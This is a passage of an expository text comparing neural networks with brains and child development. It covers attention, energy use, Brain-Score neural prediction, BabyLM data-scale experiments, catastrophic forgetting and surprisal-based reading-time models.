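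Antikythera's *Ourselves*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, points out that a large enough network of simple units can in principle approximate a network of complex ones. This is a good reply to the claim that point neurons limit what AI can do. But a unit still isn't equivalent to a neuron, so comparing a model's unit count with a brain's neuron count means little.

### Wiring

Standard networks ignore Dale's principle, so one unit can excite some of its targets and inhibit others. The two-pixel edge detector had a weight of 2 from the left pixel and −1 from the right. A network that also detects the opposite edge would need a second unit with the weights swapped, so each pixel would excite one detector and inhibit the other. A cortical neuron that excites its targets would need an extra inhibitory cell to inhibit the second detector.

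Connections in the cortex are also sparse. A neuron receives thousands of inputs, a tiny fraction of the billions of neurons in a human cortex, whereas each unit in a fully connected artificial layer receives input from every unit in the layer below. Hu and colleagues add that brains keep changing their wiring, as the small spines that carry synapses grow and disappear during learning. Most artificial networks change only the strengths of fixed connections.

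The cortex is recurrent, meaning that it has loops, and it has many of them, both within areas and from higher areas back to lower ones. In a standard convolutional network, activity goes only from input to output. Storrs and Kriegeskorte take the success of such networks as proof that a system can name objects largely without feedback, but they also cite work in which recurrence considerably improved recognition under difficult conditions. A language transformer has no loops between its layers either. Its only loop is through its output, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

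Attention, the step that weights tokens against each other, is the part of a transformer that is hardest to find in a brain. To process "it", the model computes a score for each earlier token, converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. If the only tokens scored are "dog" at 2 and "street" at 0, "dog" gets 88% of the weight. Attention requires a separate record of every earlier token and the same tables of weights at every position in the text, and neuroscientists know of no brain circuit that works this way.

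Theorists have proposed counterparts to attention in the brain. Attention has the same mathematical form as a step of recall in a modern version of the Hopfield network, a model of associative memory, so some have compared it with retrieval in the hippocampus. Others suggest that astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that contact many synapses, could help carry out the calculation. These proposals show that biological parts might be able to compute something like attention, but recordings would be needed to show that they do.

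### Energy

According to Hu and colleagues, the brain uses about 20 watts of power, while the equipment for large language models uses megawatts, both to train the models and to run them. Training and running a model need separate comparisons with the brain.

A computer cluster that draws one megawatt while training a model uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in three and a half hours, as much as a brain running at 20 watts uses in 20 years. This comparison is biased in the brain's favor because it leaves out the evolution that had already shaped the brain's wiring, and because a company can train a model once and run many copies, which nobody can do with an educated brain.

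One megawatt would power 50,000 brains, but a data centre running a model answers many people at once. A fair comparison would need the energy per answer rather than the total power. Fellous and colleagues attribute some of the high consumption to simulating networks on digital computers, whereas a brain computes directly with its physical parts. The energy gap is real, but it reflects the whole system and is weak evidence about whether the model's computations resemble a brain's.

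### Predicting brain activity

The main argument for biological plausibility is that networks trained for a task, with no brain data, can predict brain activity. Much of this work concerns the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of object recognition in monkeys and people. Over a decade ago, a team led by Daniel Yamins found that units in object-recognition networks responded to images much as IT neurons do (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*). A network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. Storrs and Kriegeskorte describe a similar result, in which the later layers of such a network beat all 27 older vision models in the comparison.

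The finding extends to hearing. In *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, networks trained to recognise speech predicted neural activity at most recording sites in squirrel monkeys better than a standard model based on the loudness of each sound frequency. A shared task is a reasonable explanation for the agreement, since nobody designed these networks to match neurons.

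Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, shows how researchers compute such predictions. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the method, and most other studies use something close to it:

1. Researchers show the same images to monkeys and to a network. They record each neuron's average response from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appears, and the activity of the units in one layer.
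2. Using 90% of the images, they fit a linear map, which is a set of weights that turns the units' activity into an estimate of each neuron's response.
3. They predict the responses to the other 10% and measure how well the predictions correlate with the recordings. They repeat this until every image has been in the test set.

Suppose the map from a model's units to one neuron has weights of 4 and 2 on two units. If a new image produces activities of 0.5 and 1 in those units, the predicted response is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4. Neurons respond differently to the same image on different occasions, so even a perfect model's predictions would not reach a correlation of 1 with the recordings. Researchers usually divide the model's correlation by the highest correlation that this noise allows. A correlation of 0.6 with a ceiling of 0.8 gives a score of 0.75. Squared, this means the model explains about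 56% of the variation that could be explained.

### What a high score can conceal

The linear map is very flexible. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), the maps contained 230 million fitted numbers on average, and fitting them to more brain data raised the scores more than any change to the models did. Storrs and Kriegeskorte note that even untrained networks with random weights predict a small but significant part of the brain activity. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with other models' scores.

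The test also runs in only one direction, from units to neurons. If half of a model's units respond to things that IT neurons do not respond to, the map can give those units weights near zero without lowering the score. *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), by Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada, used neurons to predict the units instead. The experiment used 1,320 images, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Models that explained around 50% of the variation in the neurons had many units that the neurons predicted less well. So the models seem to contain much that the recorded neurons lack, although recording more neurons might reduce the difference.

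Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who watched short videos. Models with very different designs and training scored about equally well. In most brain regions, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test. A visual area in one person's brain resembles some areas of another person's brain more closely than others, and this pattern of similarity is much the same from person to person. A model layer that truly matches the area should show the same pattern. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and models with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test differed sharply on it. The researchers conclude that ordinary scores may be enough for choosing a tool to predict brain activity, but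 that claiming that a model computes like the brain requires more evidence.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object to the whole method. They point out that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work differently. This is a practical problem with ordinary photographs because features occur together in them. Faces share colour and texture as well as shape, so a network that responds to texture might predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape.

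A controlled experiment would separate the features, for instance by comparing photographs with line drawings. Bowers and colleagues object that Brain-Score averages over such differences, even when the original researchers varied them on purpose. They also argue that the networks explain almost no findings from the psychology of vision, and that a model of human vision should explain those findings before it is ranked on prediction.

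In defence of network models, *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues that earlier models built around easily interpreted features consistently failed to predict brain activity on a large scale, and that accurate prediction is useful in itself, for example in brain-computer interfaces. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) points to experiments in which researchers use a network to design images meant to drive a chosen neuron strongly. This is a much harder test than predicting responses to ordinary photographs, because the researchers intervene and can see whether the neuron responds as the model predicts.

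The critics are right that a good score does not establish a shared mechanism, as Gokce and colleagues, who work with these scores, also say. But prediction is still some evidence, because most possible models predict IT badly, and the clock example goes too far if it suggests otherwise. A high score shows that the network contains information the neurons carry, in a form that a linear map can read. It does not show how the network computes that information or how it learned to. On learning, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues found that human brain activity did not follow the order or layout that a biologically plausible form of backpropagation would produce, even though networks and brains may represent similar content.

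### Whether more accurate models are still becoming more brain-like

For years, networks that were better at naming objects also predicted activity in IT better, so engineers seemed to be improving models of the brain without trying to. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that this trend had reversed. They tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys and found that the most accurate networks on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses less well than some weaker ones. The neurons responded strongly to the parts of an image that contained faces, objects and things associated with faces, while the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded to the background.

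The 2025 paper extended this to other data. On Brain-Score, predictions improved as networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, then declined as accuracy rose further. At around 70%, the best explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses. EVA-02, a 2023 network that is more accurate than humans on one version of ImageNet, matched IT only as well as a small network from 2019.

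Linsley and colleagues blame training more than architecture. They trained six networks to classify images and to rely on the regions that people had marked as important. These networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the ordinary ones. This is the most persuasive part of the 2023 study because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect. The recordings were limited to 14 images per monkey and fewer than 100 neurons in all, although each image appeared in many positions.

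Larger studies have since found that predictions of brain activity level off rather than get worse. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) reports that larger versions of one image model, DINOv3, predicted higher brain areas better. Gokce and colleagues tested more than 600 models on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. More training improved the predictions by smaller and smaller amounts. Among networks with at least 40% accuracy, accuracy still correlated with how well they predicted the brain, at 0.67 and 0.72 for two training datasets.

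The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Gokce and colleagues' group starts at 40% accuracy, so it includes many networks below 70%, where Linsley and colleagues also found improvement. The overall correlation could therefore hide a modest decline among the most accurate networks. Linsley and colleagues also drew their trend through the best-predicting models at each level of accuracy, while Gokce and colleagues correlated all the models in their group. On current evidence, higher accuracy brings little or no further gain in predicting the brain, but a general decline is unproven.

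Gokce and colleagues also found that CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the visual cortex, predicted brain activity well after very little training, while transformers at that stage did poorly. With more training, the transformers caught up and could overtake it. Brain-like wiring seems to help most when data are scarce, as they are for an animal. Once data are plentiful, networks with and without it score about the same, so we cannot tell from the score which is built more like a brain.

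## Compare the training history with a child's upbringing

Brain-like wiring helps most when data are scarce, and a child's data are extremely scarce by the standards of a language model.

### The data gap

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the number of words a child has heard by age five at about 50 million. That is around 45 words per waking minute. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts the total by age 13 at about 100 million. It also reports that Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. English text averages about three-quarters of a word per token, so that is about 11 trillion words.

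The same calculation can be done for vision. Young children are awake for about ten hours a day, or 3,650 hours a year. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) write that large video models are usually trained on millions of hours of video. The table uses one million.

| Experience | Child | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age 5 | 50 million | 11 trillion | 220,000 to 1 |
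| Words by age 13 | 100 million | 11 trillion | 110,000 to 1 |
| Hours of vision by age 5 | 18,000 | 1 million | 55 to 1 |

At the five-year-old's rate, a child would need about 1.1 million years to hear as many words as Llama 3 trained on. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for early childhood and 1 to 10 trillion for models, so a model may train on ten thousand to a million times as many words as a child hears, depending on the child and the model.

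The visual gap is far smaller and can disappear. Aw and colleagues use 7,000 hours of video as their large and varied training set, less than two years of a child's waking life. But such a collection has more variety than a child's view, because a child sees the same few rooms over and over, often blurred by her own movement. Standard methods for learning from images do much worse on video from children's head cameras than on curated photographs.

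### What else a child has

The two kinds of training history also differ in ways that a word count leaves out:

- Speech comes together with sight and touch. A parent who talks about a cup is often holding it, pointing at it or handing it over.
- A child has a body. She can drop the cup and find out what happens, while a language model only gets other people's descriptions of dropped cups.
- Other people respond to her. They answer, correct her and look where she is looking, and they talk to small children in short, repetitive sentences about whatever is nearby.
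- She matures in a fixed order. Newborns see only blurred shapes, which some researchers have imitated in training, and the speech around a child grows more complex as she does. A model normally gets its text in random order.

Fellous and colleagues add that living things learn on many timescales, from seconds to the millennia of evolution. Language models have only two, a long pretraining and then use.

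### Language models on a child's ration of words

BabyLM, the competition to train models on an amount of text realistic for a child, has one class for models trained on 100 million words and another for 10 million. Only part of its standard 100-million-word collection is language a child would hear. About 29 million words are transcripts of conversations with children, and most of the rest is children's stories, film subtitles and a simplified Wikipedia.

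The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score nearly 90%, and the pooled judgement of 20 people scores 96%.

Bazin and colleagues compared the results of nine studies and competitions. The best model was GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words. Training on 100 million words raised its score by just five points, to 86%, which is close to an individual adult's score. But only a third of GPT-BERT's training text was the standard BabyLM collection. Another third was written by a language model that had trained on far more text than any child hears.

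The models do worse on the constructions that linguists argue about most. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the "is" of the main clause to the front and ask "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who went by word order alone might move the first "is" instead and ask "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children rarely hear sentences that show which rule is right, so many linguists conclude that some knowledge of grammar must be innate. Networks trained on transcripts of speech to children did not follow the correct rule. GPT-2, an older design that only predicts the next word, was barely better than guessing at forming questions, and raising its training text from 10 to 50 million words made no difference. By about age five, children process sentences much as adults do.

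The models still do best on grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best new entry trained on 100 million words in the 2025 competition averaged 58.4 across the language tests, below the 63.0 of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which the organisers retrained as a baseline. The best entry trained on 10 million words averaged 58.3, so that year's entrants gained almost nothing from ten times the text. Another study at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words fall well short of children at working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Models on this scale also can't reliably pick up a new task from a few examples in their input. The mechanism for that seems to develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

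*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a model built to the 2026 rules that learns how to split words into pieces. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 78.2% on BLiMP, compared with 74.7% for the GPT-2 baseline. It scored 55.4% on basic knowledge of the world, where guessing gives 50%, and 22.3% on tracking which objects were in which box after a series of moves, where guessing gives 20%.

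Results in other languages look similar. The 2026 competition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, which Choshen and colleagues drew from a larger collection, BabyBabelLM. That collection contains child-appropriate text in 45 languages, though only nine reach the equivalent of 100 million English words (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025, *BabyBabelLM*). Small models trained on those nine typically scored above 80% at matching verbs to their subjects and near chance on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. In a separate Chinese competition, the best of 18 teams scored 61.0 on language understanding with a model trained on at most 102 million words, compared with 66.0 for a standard model trained on a much larger collection (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*).

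Researchers disagree about what these scores show. Wilcox and the other organisers of the first competition (2025) concluded that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by cognitively plausible means. Bazin and colleagues object that no model consistently reaches human level, and that even the small dataset sizes understate how much language the models see. Ten passes through 100 million words give a model a billion words of exposure, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers used to defend unlimited repetition, arguing that people can return to their memories, and introduced the present limit only in 2025. The experiments disprove the idea that neural networks need trillions of words to learn any grammar, but nobody has yet trained one to match a five-year-old's command of language using only the input a child of that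 age has received.

### Adding pictures, feedback and order

Some BabyLM entrants have tried to add what plain text leaves out. One track pairs half of the training words with pictures. No entry beat the organisers' baselines in that track in 2024, and neither did the only entry in 2025. The baselines averaged at most 55.8 on the language tests, below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT reached on text alone, although the designs differ too much for a direct comparison.

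In another track, a larger language model acts as a teacher. The 2025 winner had its student model finish stories, which the teacher marked for coherence, readability and creativity. Its average score was 54.4, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is not yet as effective as ordinary training on text. Entrants have also ordered the text from simple to complex, for example by sentence length or variety of vocabulary, without consistent gains. Some schemes that choose the next text based on the model's progress do help, but they resemble a child's schooling even less.

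Captioned photographs and a teacher that marks stories are poor substitutes for an upbringing. A child can push an object and see it move, or be handed a cup by a parent, and these additions provide neither experience. The failures are therefore evidence against these particular additions, but they leave open whether a body or a family would help.

Changing the kind of text also makes little difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't learn as children do, since a good model of a child should be sensitive to what a child hears. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because researchers disagree about how much speech addressed to the child matters even for children. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, adults seldom talk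 directly to small children, yet the children still learn to speak.

### Recordings of individual children

Competition datasets mix the experience of many children with text that no toddler reads. Feng and colleagues instead trained models on transcripts of what particular children heard. The transcripts came from BabyView, a collection of home videos recorded by head-mounted cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. The 20 English-speaking families each contributed between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, for a total of 2.8 million.

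On a grammar test with simple vocabulary, models trained on data from a single family averaged about 55%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-2 trained on data from all 20 families reached 67%. Its other abilities hardly improved: its ratings of how similar two words are in meaning correlated with people's at only 0.15, and it still scored at chance on knowledge of the world. Training on child-adult conversations written by GPT-4 produced steadier gains on most tests as the amount of text grew. Feng and colleagues suggest that such text may be richer and more varied than real talk at home.

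Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. Models tended to do better when the speech had more varied sentence patterns and more exchanges between child and caregiver, features that developmental psychologists also associate with good input for children. Feng and colleagues then tested a more direct link to children, using parents' reports of which words their child could say. The models' probabilities for those words predicted the age at which children learn them no better than a count of how often each word occurs.

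The largest family's transcripts contain less than a tenth of what a child hears in a year and leave out everything the camera recorded, so we can't conclude from them that a home contains too little information for learning about the world.

### Learning from children's video

In an earlier experiment, described in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on both the pictures and the speech from 61 hours of video, recorded by a camera that one boy wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match frames with the transcribed words spoken at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it then chose the right picture about 62% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. A general-purpose learner can therefore connect some words with things using a small part of one child's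 experience. The experiment didn't show how a child picks words out of a stream of sound, because people had already transcribed the speech. The network also learned little about how objects behave.

Aw and colleagues addressed the second problem without using words. They call their system a Zero-shot World Model, where "zero-shot" means that it performs tasks without any training examples for them. The main version learned from 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children, about as much as one child sees in three months.

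The network is a transformer that learns from pairs of frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. It divides each frame into 1,024 small square patches, receives the whole first frame and a random tenth of the second, and predicts the rest:

```
input:   frame 1 (all 1,024 patches) + frame 2 (about 102 patches)
output:  the whole of frame 2
error:   average of (predicted pixel - actual pixel)²
```

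A tenth of a frame is too little to show what the objects look like, so the network has to get their appearance from the first frame. It uses the visible patches of the second frame to work out how things have moved. Very few patches contain most of that information. In a test on other videos, showing 1% of the second frame removed 65% of the prediction error, and showing 10% removed 90%.

To get an answer out of the trained network, the researchers change its input slightly, run it again and compare the two predictions. The changes build on each other:

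1. To follow a point, they paint a small white dot on it in the first frame. If the dot is 100 pixels from the left edge and the two predictions differ most at 112, the point has moved 12 pixels to the right.
2. To judge distance, they use views from a left and a right camera as the two frames. Near points shift more between the views than far ones, so a point that shifts by 20 pixels is nearer than one that shifts by 5.
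3. To outline an object, they place one of its patches at a new position in the second frame and let the network fill in the rest. Whatever moves along with the patch belongs to the same object. They keep the corners of the picture still, so that the network doesn't treat the change as a movement of the camera.
4. To test intuitive physics, they show where a hand has moved to and let the network predict what happens to the objects it touches.

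The table gives results for the larger of the two networks, which has a billion weights. Overlap is the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the area they cover together.

| Task | Children's video | 7,000 hours of varied video | Another system, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a point | 65.0% | 74.0% | 62.5% (trained with labels) |
| Which of two points is farther | 89.3% | 96.1% | 100% (trained with labels, two views) |
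| Outlining objects (overlap) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 (trained with labels) |
| Predicting the effect of a hand | 95% | 100% | 96% (V-JEPA 2, no labels) |

V-JEPA 2 is a video model normally trained on a large collection of internet video. When Aw and colleagues trained a version of it on the children's recordings, it scored only 37% on physics, so the training method matters a great deal when the data come from children. Two further experiments support this. Hiding 90% of both frames, rather than 90% of just the second, cut the smaller network's accuracy on distance from 94% to 72%. Leaving the network unchanged but reading it by a standard method, which looks for patches with similar internal activity, lowered accuracy from 94% to 87%.

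The most childlike version trained on 132 hours of recordings from one child. It went through them once, in the order they were made, with the clips shuffled only within each day. It still did about as well as the main version on most tasks, which is impressive because neural networks often forget earlier material when they learn in sequence.

Some of the network's scores look better than they are. On the distance test, people scored 84.5% from a single picture, while the network had two views. A physics prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame, which is a lenient standard, and finer measurements showed weaker predictions when one object rested on another. Also, 868 hours of this video is not the same as a baby's first three months, because the children were between five months and five years old and the recordings include a good deal of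 walking, reaching and play that newborns don't do.

The system has no names or categories for the objects it outlines. With only two frames, it can't represent that a toy still exists behind a cushion. If several outcomes are possible, it predicts a blurred average of them. Its ability to judge distance emerges first and its ability to outline objects last. Aw and colleagues warn that this order partly reflects the difficulty of the tests, and comparable measurements from children are lacking. The system also didn't learn the procedures it uses to query itself. The researchers wrote them, and they suggest that evolution might have given children something equivalent.

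### Evolution as a child's pretraining

That suggestion leads to the most common defence of training on so much data. A newborn's brain comes from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a model starts from random numbers. On this view, pretraining only makes up for the evolution the model missed, so the fair comparison is between a child and a model that has already been pretrained.

Anthony Zador, the neuroscientist who later led the October 2026 workshop paper, examined the idea in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He accepts a good part of it. Spiders hunt without being taught and foals walk within hours of birth, so much of what animals can do must come from wiring that they inherit. But everything they inherit has to pass through the genome, and the genome is small:

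```
genome:   3 billion letters x 2 bits            =  6 billion bits (0.75 gigabytes)
wiring:   100 trillion connections x 37 bits    =  3,700 trillion bits
```

Each letter of DNA is one of four, so it takes 2 bits to store. Recording which of 100 billion neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits. A full list of a human brain's connections would therefore take up about 600,000 times as much space as the entire genome. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at the common 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times the size of the genome.

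The genome can still specify a lot with few bits, because a short rule can produce a large, regular structure. The rule "connect each cell to its neighbours" is the same length however many cells there are. The genome can therefore encode the brain's layout, its learning rules and some strong expectations about the world, but it is too small to hold an encyclopedia's worth of facts. English is also far too young for evolution to have encoded its vocabulary, and children of any ancestry learn it if they grow up with it.

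Some of a child's advantage over models may lie in what evolution gave her at birth, so her efficiency doesn't prove that her brain has a better all-purpose learning method. A network that starts from scratch may need extra data to make up for that advantage. But the evolution argument doesn't make the training history plausible. The trillions of words used to train Llama 3 are full of facts and phrases that no genome carries, so most of what pretraining puts into the weights has no counterpart in evolution. Evolution looks more like the work of the engineers, who tried out many designs and training methods and kept the ones that learned well.

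The Zero-shot World Model's design and question procedures are compact enough to be encoded in a genome, and it learned the rest from video. It is evidence that a small inheritance and a child's visual experience could be enough for some basic abilities, but it doesn't show that babies work this way. Nobody has yet demonstrated anything comparable for language.

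## Compare memory and language processing with those of people

A girl who starts learning Spanish at six doesn't lose the English she has spoken since she was two. Since the 1980s, artificial neural networks have had trouble keeping what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new. This problem is a useful test of a network's cognitive plausibility because psychologists had already measured how people forget.

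### Why new learning overwrites old learning

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network by backpropagation on the 17 sums that add 1 to a single digit until it got them all right, then trained it on the sums that add 2. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training. After 10 rounds it was 1%, and after 15 the network couldn't answer any of them.

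People do much better on a similar task. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then learned a new adjective for each nonsense syllable. They also forgot the old pairs, but gradually.

A network forgets because its tasks share weights. Suppose the correct output is 1 for task A and −1 for task B. Each output is the sum of a shared weight and a weight that only that task uses. Training on a task changes both of its weights by the same amount.

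| Stage | Shared weight | A's own weight | B's own weight | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After training on B | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| After training on A and B in alternation | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The tasks don't conflict, since the last row solves both. But while the network trains on B alone, no error from A moves the shared weight back. Networks can reduce the damage by using fewer units for each item, so that items overlap less. French points out that less overlap also makes it harder for a network to generalise to new cases.

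People may avoid the problem by having two memory systems. In a 1995 theory by James McClelland and colleagues, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the cortex learns from them slowly, mixed with older material, much like the alternating training in the last row. Neurons replay patterns from waking life during sleep, but according to Etter the exact role of this replay is still unknown.

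People and animals also sometimes lose old learning when they learn something new. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They relearned the first interval no faster than if they had never known it. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch back quickly. Brashers-Krug and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* that people can lose a newly learned movement when they learn a conflicting one, but only under some conditions. They suggest that a new skill becomes stable through consolidation.

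### Continual learning in language models

A language model in ordinary use doesn't forget in this way, because its weights no longer change. Forgetting becomes a problem again when developers try to teach it something new. Fellous and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that attempts at continual learning (adding knowledge over time without losing what is already there) degrade the original training. The weights hold a great deal from the training text, so their claim that language models have no long-term memories goes too far. The models lack a reliable way to add to what the weights already hold.

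Researchers have found ways to reduce forgetting. Some methods protect the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. In the example above, fixing the shared weight at 0.5 after task A would force B's own weight to −1.5, and both outputs would be right. Other methods replay old examples, or imitations of them, during new training. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they updated all the weights, but by only 11% when they updated just the few memory entries most specific to the new facts. Even an 11% loss would add up quickly in a system that learned something every day.

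Many AI assistants seem to remember earlier conversations. Usually the software has saved notes in a file and puts the relevant ones into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. This doesn't change the weights, so notes avoid catastrophic forgetting completely. If deleting a note makes the knowledge disappear, the knowledge was never in the weights. Notes are also easy to inspect and correct, but the model has to process them again each time, and they suit facts better than skills. A person who can't form new memories and relies on a diary is in a similar position. Notes are good enough for an assistant that needs to know a customer's address, but as a model of human memory they leave out the main part, which is that experience gradually changes the system itself.

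### Using surprisal to predict reading times

People slow down at words they didn't expect. Surprisal expresses how unexpected a word is as minus the logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

```
surprisal = -log2( probability of the word, given the preceding words )
```

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. At 1/8 it is 3 bits, and at 1/1,000 about 10. Surprisal theory holds that the effort of processing a word rises in a straight line with its surprisal. Since language models produce exactly these probabilities, researchers can check whether a model's expectations resemble a reader's:

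1. People read a text while an eye tracker, or a key they press for each new word, records the time spent on every word.
2. The model processes the same text, which gives a surprisal for each word. If a word consists of several tokens, their surprisals are added.
3. A statistical model predicts the reading times from simple properties such as the length of the word and its position in the sentence.
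4. The researchers add surprisal to the statistical model and measure how much its predictions improve.

If each bit adds 4 milliseconds, for instance, a 10-bit word should take 28 milliseconds longer than a 3-bit word of the same length.

For years, models that were better at predicting text also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite among transformers. They tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion weights, on the reading times of 181 people who read short stories and ten who read newspaper editorials. Within each family, the larger the model, the worse it predicted reading times.

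### Why larger models fit worse

The larger models predicted nouns, adjectives and especially names too well to match human readers. If readers give a surname a probability of 1/1,000 and a model gives it 1/10, its surprisal is 3.3 bits instead of 10, and the predicted reading time is too short. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) divided words into fifths by frequency and found the effect strongest in the rarest fifth. Larger models also made more use of words far back in the text to predict rare ones.

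The amount of training, as well as model size, affects how well a language model predicts human reading times. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested eight models at different points in their training. Most fitted the reading times best after about two billion tokens, which is less than 1% of their total training but about 15 times what a child hears by age 13. At that point, a model's size made no consistent difference to the fit, but by the end of training, larger models fitted worse.

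Prior exposure to the test passages, many of which are available online, does not explain why larger models fit human reading times worse. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, trained three small models on text that shared no more than 11 tokens in a row with any passage, and larger models still fitted worse on all five sets of reading times.

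Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. People usually look at a word for less than a quarter of a second and have to start planning the next eye movement within that time, so they have little time to work out how the word fits everything they have read. In counts from collections of up to trillions of tokens, these simple statistics correlated with reading times better than statistics based on three to five words. Language models also fitted reading times best at about the stage of training when their predictions most resembled the simple counts. These results are correlations, but the timing argument is an independent reason to take them seriously.

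Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, object that earlier studies had examined only the models' final output. They converted the activity of earlier layers into word probabilities and found that some inner layers of larger models fitted human data at least as well as smaller models did. Early layers tended to match fast measures, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word, while later layers tended to match slower ones, such as how long people take to choose which of two words continues a sentence.

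However, a model with dozens of layers gives researchers dozens of chances to find a good match. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues picked the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. Their own study tested predictions on held-out text. They measured how deep in the network most of the change in a word's surprisal occurs, and found that people read words whose surprisal settles late more slowly than equally surprising words whose surprisal settles early. The improvement in prediction was small and varied between collections of text. The inner layers therefore probably contain something relevant to human reading, but this does not show that large models are human-like inside.

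The basic finding may also depend on what people read. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them on three kinds of text. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of total reading time for three of the five models. The figures can be compared only within a row.

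| Text | 14 million weights | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Larger models fitted better on the novel and worse on the encyclopedia-style passages. The resemblance to simple word counts helped explain the decline on the news and encyclopedia-style passages, but not the results for the novel. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, so the same pattern may not hold for them.

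### The argument that surprisal theory is empty

Cotterell (July 2026) argued in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that surprisal theory predicts nothing unless there is an independent reason for choosing a particular language model, because someone can construct a model that fits any reading times.

Suppose only three words can come next, and their difficulties are 1, 2 and 3. Take 2 to the power of minus each difficulty, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and scale these so that they add up to 1:

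```
difficulty      1       2       3
probability     4/7     2/7     1/7
surprisal       0.81    1.81    2.81
```

Each surprisal is the difficulty minus 0.19, so the theory fits perfectly, but it would have fitted just as well if the difficulties had been in the reverse order.

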